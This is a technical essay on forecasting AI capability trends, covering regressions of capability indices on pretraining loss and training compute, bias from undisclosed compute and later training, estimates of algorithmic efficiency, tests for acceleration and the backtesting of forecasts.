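GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. A line fitted to these four models has the wrong sign, with scores falling 0.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. Adding a variable that marks o1 and o3 as reasoning models reverses the sign. Each 0.01 reduction then goes with a score 3.7 points higher, and reasoning models score about 19 points higher at the same loss. Four models are far too few to estimate three coefficients with any confidence, but the change of sign shows that loss can be a badly misleading predictor when the regression leaves out later training.

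Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. It also teaches the model to write out long reasoning before answering, which raises its benchmark scores. The loss test measures how well the base model predicts text written by someone else. Pachocki's post also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity.

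### The missing break in capability

A sevenfold acceleration in pretraining should show up in capability if pretraining matters at all. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluations that METR uses alongside the MCI.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the forum user nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by developer and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suggests this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. OpenAI's capability therefore accelerated while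 its loss was nearly flat, and did not accelerate again when its loss began to fall quickly.

METR offered a tentative explanation in a research note on 5 December, a format it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll, the note proposes that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and the balance between this kind of progress and progress in lowering loss has varied among OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both kinds of progress.

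This can explain the missing break only if gains from output tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. Suppose that OpenAI's index score rises by 14 points a year throughout, close to the ECI frontier's rate since late 2024, and that each 0.01 reduction in loss adds half a point. Pretraining then contributed 1.1 points a year before the break and 7.8 after it, so the contribution from everything else must have fallen from 12.9 points a year to 6.2. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from later training to pretraining, but nothing published so far confirms it.

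The calculation also limits how much a given fall in loss can raise ECI scores. At 3.7 points per 0.01, the estimate from the four models above, OpenAI's recent fall in loss would be worth 58 points a year. But GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the ECI in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 within a year. Even if later training had contributed nothing, an annual gain of 14 points would imply at most 0.9 points per 0.01. The estimate of 3.7 may be too high because GPT-4.5 probably owes part of its lead over GPT-4o to better later training. Loss on OpenAI's code may also have fallen faster in 2026 than loss on the kinds of text that matter for other benchmarks.

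Giving every model the same small budget of output tokens could test METR's explanation. If the explanation is right, the 2026 break should be clearer in those results than in the ECI. Epoch AI's related finding for 2024 is that the only measure showing no acceleration came from WeirdML V2, which allows a model five attempts at a task and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break.

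### Adding a variable for later training

A scaling regression that uses loss therefore needs another term:

capability = a − p × loss + q × later training + residual

Leaving out the last term biases the estimate of p whenever loss and later training change together. In the invented example, frontier scores rise by 11.5 points a year, of which 6.5 come from more compute and 5 from better methods. Suppose 3 of those 5 points come from better pretraining and 2 from later training, and loss falls by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Loss then falls by 0.0475 a year. Regressing scores on loss alone attributes all 11.5 points to pretraining and gives 2.4 points per 0.01 reduction in loss, when the true value is 2. A forecaster using that estimate would still predict 11.5 points a year if later training stopped improving, although the true gain would be 9.5. If loss stopped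 falling while later training kept improving, the forecast would be zero and the true gain 2 points a year.

Compute spent on reinforcement learning would be a natural measure of later training, but developers rarely publish that either. An indicator variable for reasoning models is easy to add, but its coefficient combines several effects because, as Epoch AI notes, developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation while answering and explicit reasoning tokens within the same few months. Comparing models with the same loss is cleaner. GPT-4o and o1 differ by 15.5 points at a loss of about 0.904, which estimates the gain from later training without requiring an estimate of p.

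Release date is a poor proxy for later training. If the index rises by 14 points a year both before and after the break in loss, a regression on loss and release date attributes all the progress to release date and estimates p as zero. This would be correct only if later training had improved at a constant rate, which it didn't, according to METR's explanation.

### What one developer's data can and cannot give

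A loss series from one developer can be used to estimate how fast its pretraining is improving and whether the pace has changed. With index scores, it can also be used to divide progress roughly between pretraining and later training. But the loss series can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Ho and colleagues could attempt that only because they had compute figures as well as release dates for their models. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP for the same reason. Publishing compute for even a few of the 13 models, spread across the range, would help outsiders convert the rest of the series into effective compute.

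Developers can also shift the division between pretraining and later training. oaoage reports Kaplan's warning that developers can change their loss figures by how they organize training or format the evaluation. If a developer moves worked solutions to programming problems from later training into pretraining, its loss on code may fall without much change in the finished model. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A value of p estimated before such a limit would then poorly predict what happened after it.

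### Comparing developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so a lower figure for one company doesn't mean that its model is better. According to oaoage, Kaplan's article says that only the slopes are comparable. Even slopes need some care, because the same improvement lowers loss by less in absolute terms on very predictable code. If every loss on one test set is half as large as on another, every slope is also half as large. The ratio of a developer's slopes before and after a break in the trend is safer to compare, because a constant factor cancels out. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before then.

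An analyst who combines the two series should give each developer its own intercept, which absorbs any constant difference between the test sets. But the intercepts also absorb any constant difference in the quality of later training, so they can't show which developer gets more capability from the same pretraining.

For levels to be comparable, developers would have to test their base models on the same text and report loss in units that don't depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte is such a unit:

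bits per byte = loss / ( ln 2 × average bytes per token )

Suppose two models read the same text. One has a loss of 0.90 per token and averages 3.5 bytes per token, while the other has a loss of 1.00 and averages 4.2 bytes. The second predicts the text better, at 0.34 bits per byte against 0.37, despite its higher loss per token. bluequbits' *Chasing 1.18 BPB* (2026) describes a March 2026 contest in which OpenAI scored small models in bits per byte on FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

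Frontier models may have trained on public text, so an outside evaluator could test each developer's base model on a private collection instead, with the same formatting and the same amount of preceding text. The collection should cover many subjects, because low perplexity on one kind of text does not guarantee low perplexity on another. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) uses many separate domains for this reason. Results by domain would also show whether OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 extends beyond code.

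## From a fitted curve to a forecast

The simplest way to forecast is to plot a capability index against release date and extend the line. This needs no compute figures, so it can include every tested frontier model. A forecast that depends on how fast compute will grow also needs the coefficients b and d, and errors in the compute figures then matter much more.

### Extrapolating by release date

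In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the models that set a new capability record on release. The record rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One unit equals about 23 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the record rose by nearly 13 ECI points a year.

Extending the line from October 2025 adds 1.65 units by October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert the result into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Uncertainty in the yearly rate alone would produce an interval about that wide, so the interval does not account for a change in the rate or errors in the conversion. The line has predicted well so far. It implies an ECI score of about 163 in October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scored 166.

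Release date is a proxy for all the changes over time, including more training compute, better methods and longer reasoning. If compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the date trend is d + b × g. Extending it assumes that compute growth and efficiency gains will both continue at their past rates, or that a change in one will offset a change in the other.

The trend also covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's variant of the ECI, 6.9 points above its best released model. Anthropic's released models had gained 9.5 points on that scale since June, so the internal lead equaled three to four months of progress at that rate.

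### Tests for acceleration

A single straight line may not fit the trend. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with the yearly gain rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units. That is a ratio of 1.95, just short of the doubling they required before declaring an acceleration. Even that test often gave false alarms in their simulations. Their result does not independently confirm the ECI break, because it also uses Epoch AI's benchmark data.

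Three years at the later rate would add 2.07 units instead of 1.65. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, that would make the time horizon nearly five times as long.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fits each curve to the early data, measures its errors over the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats. On three of four capability measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models began higher and rose two to three times as fast.

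Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can give very different forecasts for three years. The three measures that accelerated also focus on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for reinforcement learning. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

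Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated more recently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

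The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

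Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, so the industry's frontier has not doubled its speed twice. If reinforcement learning caused both speedups, they are no reason to expect another doubling.

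Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has the constant-size units that any claim of acceleration requires.

### When biased coefficients still give the right forecast

Classical errors in compute make the fitted b too small and the fitted d too large. In the invented example, with a reliability of 0.73, b is fitted as 7.3 instead of 10, and d as 6.8 instead of 5. The table compares the resulting one-year forecasts with the true gains.

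| Growth of compute over the next year | Fitted forecast | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 orders of magnitude, as before | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| None | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 1.3 orders of magnitude, twice as fast | 16.2 | 18.0 |

The two biases cancel exactly if compute keeps growing at its past rate. Otherwise, the forecast is wrong by

(1 − reliability) × b × (past growth − future growth)

for each year. A forecaster who expects the trend to continue therefore gains nothing from correcting the slope, and can just as well extrapolate by date. A forecaster who wants to know what a slowdown or a legal cap on compute would do needs the corrected slope. Over three years without compute growth, the uncorrected one overstates progress by 5.3 points.

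The cancellation also requires measuring past and future compute in the same way. Suppose outsiders' estimates grew by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year while true compute grew by 0.4. If the estimates drift only with date, the fitted coefficients are still 10 points per order of magnitude and 5 points per year. Projecting another 0.65 for next year gives a forecast of 11.5 points, which is correct if the trend is unchanged. Switching to an accurate projection of 0.4 without also correcting the past estimates lowers the forecast to 9 points.

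Ho and colleagues' results show a similar cancellation in real data. They estimated the effect of compute in several ways, and the last column below adds compute growth of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year to each estimate.

| Source of the slope | Units per tenfold compute | Units per year at fixed compute | Units per year on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 models | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Regression that includes date | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
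| Average of three Llama generations | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 models | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| All models, ignoring date | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The on-trend forecasts are almost identical and close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues got from release date alone. If compute stopped growing, the forecasts would range from 0.21 to 0.40 units a year, or about 5 to 9 ECI points.

The regression that includes date gives a slope 0.73 times the Llama average and a higher date coefficient. Classical measurement error with a reliability of 0.73 would produce this pattern. But the slopes for individual Llama generations differ by more than this gap, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

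### Why compute and efficiency are hard to separate

Even exact compute figures would leave the split between b and d uncertain, because compute and efficiency have risen together. Suppose an analyst has twenty frontier models released evenly over three years. Their log compute deviates from its trend by only 0.15 orders of magnitude, and their scores scatter by 3 points. The standard error of b is then 4.5 points, nearly half its true value of 10. The total yearly gain has a standard error of only 0.8 points, because estimating it doesn't require separating the effects of compute and efficiency.

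Comparing models of different sizes from one family avoids much of this problem, since the developer trained them with the same methods. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated their main slope within generations of Llama models. Their sample was small, with four models in each of three generations.

A slope estimated this way still might not hold if compute stopped growing, because efficiency gains can depend on compute. Davidson stresses that many improvements help more in larger training runs. If runs stopped growing, developers would miss out on that extra benefit.

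Research also uses compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, halving research compute would slow software progress by 27%, so d in the invented example would fall from 5 points a year to about 3.7. A cap on individual training runs might leave d at 5, or raise it if developers moved the spare chips to research. A forecast that assumes compute stops growing should therefore specify whether the limit applies to single runs or to all of a company's chips.

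Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share below half.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

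Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* but could use only about 60% of them, because the rest lacked a published parameter count, training data size or other necessary figure. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year (95% interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold).

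By this estimate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. The researchers attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to scale, but warned that this split is uncertain because larger models and better methods often arrived together.

The later *Rosetta Stone* study gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues took the average slope from the Llama models, used it to subtract the effect of compute from each frontier model's score, and measured how fast the remainder rose. They left out distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the teacher's. The results range from no gain to 50-fold a year across the three Llama generations, mainly because their slopes differ.

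Undisclosed compute affects the second step of this method. The Llama slope is based on good figures, but the frontier trend depends on estimates of frontier models' compute. If those estimates were accurate at the start of a two-year period and four times too high at the end, the calculated efficiency gain would be half the true one, sixfold a year instead of twelvefold.

Ho and colleagues also looked directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Depending on the capability level, the compute needed fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They warn about cases such as GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Annualizing that single comparison would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

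| Study | Treatment of undisclosed compute | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Dropped models without the necessary figures | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, Llama slope | Known compute for the slope, estimates for the frontier | 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression with date | Used models with available estimates | 20-fold |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Mainly "Confident" and "Likely" estimates | 16-fold to 60-fold |
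| Patel and Han, 2026 | Trained their own small models | 1.9-fold |

The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while the capability index used in 2025 also reflects reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the increase from 2.7-fold to sixfold is not by itself evidence of acceleration. Patel and Han know exactly how much compute they used, but their largest runs were about a million times smaller than a frontier run. They also suggest that newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

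For a scenario where compute stops growing, roughly threefold to tenfold a year seems a reasonable starting range. The higher estimates come from methods that errors in compute or a few unusual models can easily inflate.

### Kaplan's claim about recent progress

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. A rough check on his claim is the disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

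Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used at most five times as much compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on the ECI, a fivefold increase adds 7. GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI, and the best model of 2025 scored 154. A Claude model that beat this record with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would score at least 28 points higher than GPT-4, and compute would explain at most a quarter of the difference.

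Compute could explain half only if a tenfold increase were worth 20 points or if GPT-4 had used only a fifth of the estimated amount. The second is possible, since Epoch AI classes the GPT-4 figure as "Speculative". Still, the calculation favours Kaplan's view for any Claude model that meets both conditions.

Compute may still be important. The other three-quarters includes better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as well as any compute spent on synthetic data or a teacher model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. The disclosure is also weak evidence about other companies, which may have relied more on larger runs. It is consistent with the finding that scale mattered most before 2023, since the balance could have changed.

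Kaplan thinks a developer with no other limits might stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who agrees should expect a cap on training runs to slow progress less than older regressions imply. In the invented example, if compute had grown by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.65, the expected gain under a freeze would be 7.5 points a year instead of 5.

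### Simulating a forecast

A simulation can combine all these uncertainties in one interval. Each run goes through the following steps.

1. Draw a plausible true compute value for every past model, with one shared error for each developer and an individual error for each model.
2. Draw b and d together from the fits that match those values.
3. Draw the future growth of compute under the chosen scenario.
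4. Draw the future pace of efficiency gains, which should be lower if the scenario also restricts research compute.
5. Draw a curve shape, giving more weight to shapes that predicted held-out data well.
6. Start from the current record, add the resulting gain, and add scatter for the next leading model.

After several thousand runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results give a 90% interval. The compute values in the first step should come from a model of true compute, such as the Bayesian one described earlier. Adding random errors to the recorded figures and refitting would flatten the slope a second time.

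The second step must draw b and d jointly because their errors offset each other. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for the total trend of 11.5 points a year and 2 points for b. Drawing b and d separately would give the trend a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about twice the correct value.

The next table applies the procedure to a two-year forecast in the invented example, with a straight trend and illustrative uncertainties. The last two columns show each input's contribution to the forecast's standard deviation, in index points.

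| Input | Assumed standard deviation | Compute growth continues | Training compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past yearly trend | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Slope b | 2 points | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Past growth of compute | 0.1 orders of magnitude | 0 | 2.0 |
| Change in compute growth | 0.15 orders of magnitude, or none if frozen | 3.0 | 0 |
| Change in yearly efficiency gains | 2 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Scatter of the leading model | 2 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |
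| All inputs combined | | 5.8 | 5.9 |

If compute growth continues, the expected gain is 23 points, with a 90% interval of 13.5 to 32.5. The largest source of uncertainty is the future pace of efficiency gains, and the slope contributes little. If training compute is frozen, the expected gain is 10 points, with a 90% interval of about 0 to 20. In this case, the slope and past compute growth both contribute substantially to the uncertainty, and both depend on figures that developers don't disclose. Knowing both exactly would reduce the combined standard deviation from 5.9 to 4.9 points.

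Skipping the correction for classical error would move the frozen forecast from 10 to 13.5 points without widening its interval. This shift is more misleading than the extra uncertainty because readers cannot detect it from the result.

Curve shape can affect the forecast more than everything else in the table. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the yearly gain increases by half each year instead of staying constant. That curve gives a gain of 35 points over two years, and including it raises the top of the 90% interval for continued growth from 32.5 to 41 points. Past data provide little evidence on whether 30% is too high or too low, so the forecaster should publish the weight given to each shape.

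### How accurate past forecasts have been

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) used older models to test how well benchmark scores can be extrapolated from training compute. Fits to smaller models predicted the average scores of models trained with ten times the compute on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, with an average error of 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the error was 18 points. This supports forecasting an average over many tasks, but outsiders predicting the scores of today's closed models would have larger errors because they must also guess the compute.

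Forecasts by release date have tended to miss changes in pace. To make the test difficult, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year. All the models that set records after October 2024 were reasoning models.

The size of the miss depends on where the fitted data begin. In Epoch AI's ECI table from late 2025, six models set successive records between March 2022 and May 2024. A line fitted to their scores rises by 4.5 points a year and reaches 136 in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Starting in December 2021 adds three earlier record-holders, which raises the slope to 8.3 points a year and the forecast to 143, still 11 points too low.

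A large miss on one benchmark can come from a much smaller error in the underlying trend. Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 30% and the best model reaches 90%, a gap of 3.0 units on the logit scale. If the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, that gap equals about 14.5 points on the ECI, or roughly a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

### Backtesting with the information available at the time

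A backtest applies a forecasting method to the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what happened. Using information that nobody had then can easily make the method look better than it was. Compute estimates can introduce such information because outsiders revise them after a model's release.

In December 2026, in the thread that backslashN started, Nesov lowered his estimate of the training compute for the Claude Opus 4 models from 3 × 10²⁶ to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the earlier sensitivity example, with nine well-measured models and one frontier model, the old estimate would give a slope of 8.8 and the new one 10.4. A backtest of a forecast from mid-2026 should use the old estimate, even if the new one is closer to the truth, because the new one wasn't available then. This requires saving dated copies of compute databases, including their confidence classes.

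The late-2025 ECI table used in the test above reflects benchmarks and results that didn't exist in May 2024, so that test isn't a strict backtest either. An analyst should also refit the index using only scores published by the cutoff date, and exclude any models that were added to the database later because they turned out to be important.

A forecast can be tested on later models with or without supplying their actual compute. Supplying it tests only the scaling curve, while withholding it also tests the compute projection. Reporting both results shows whether a miss came from the curve or the projection.

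Hindsight can also influence the choice of curve. Epoch AI's comparison of curve shapes starts its ECI test in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models then, so that curve's success is better evidence of how to describe the past than of what a forecaster would have predicted. A fair test would fix the candidate curves before the cutoff or detect breaks with an automatic rule, as one of Epoch AI's eight candidates does.

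Even a careful backtest has few independent cases. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three non-overlapping six-month windows. If a method's 90% intervals contained the outcome only 60% of the time, they would still have a 22% chance of containing all three outcomes. Testing each developer separately adds cases, but a change such as the arrival of reasoning models can affect all developers at once.
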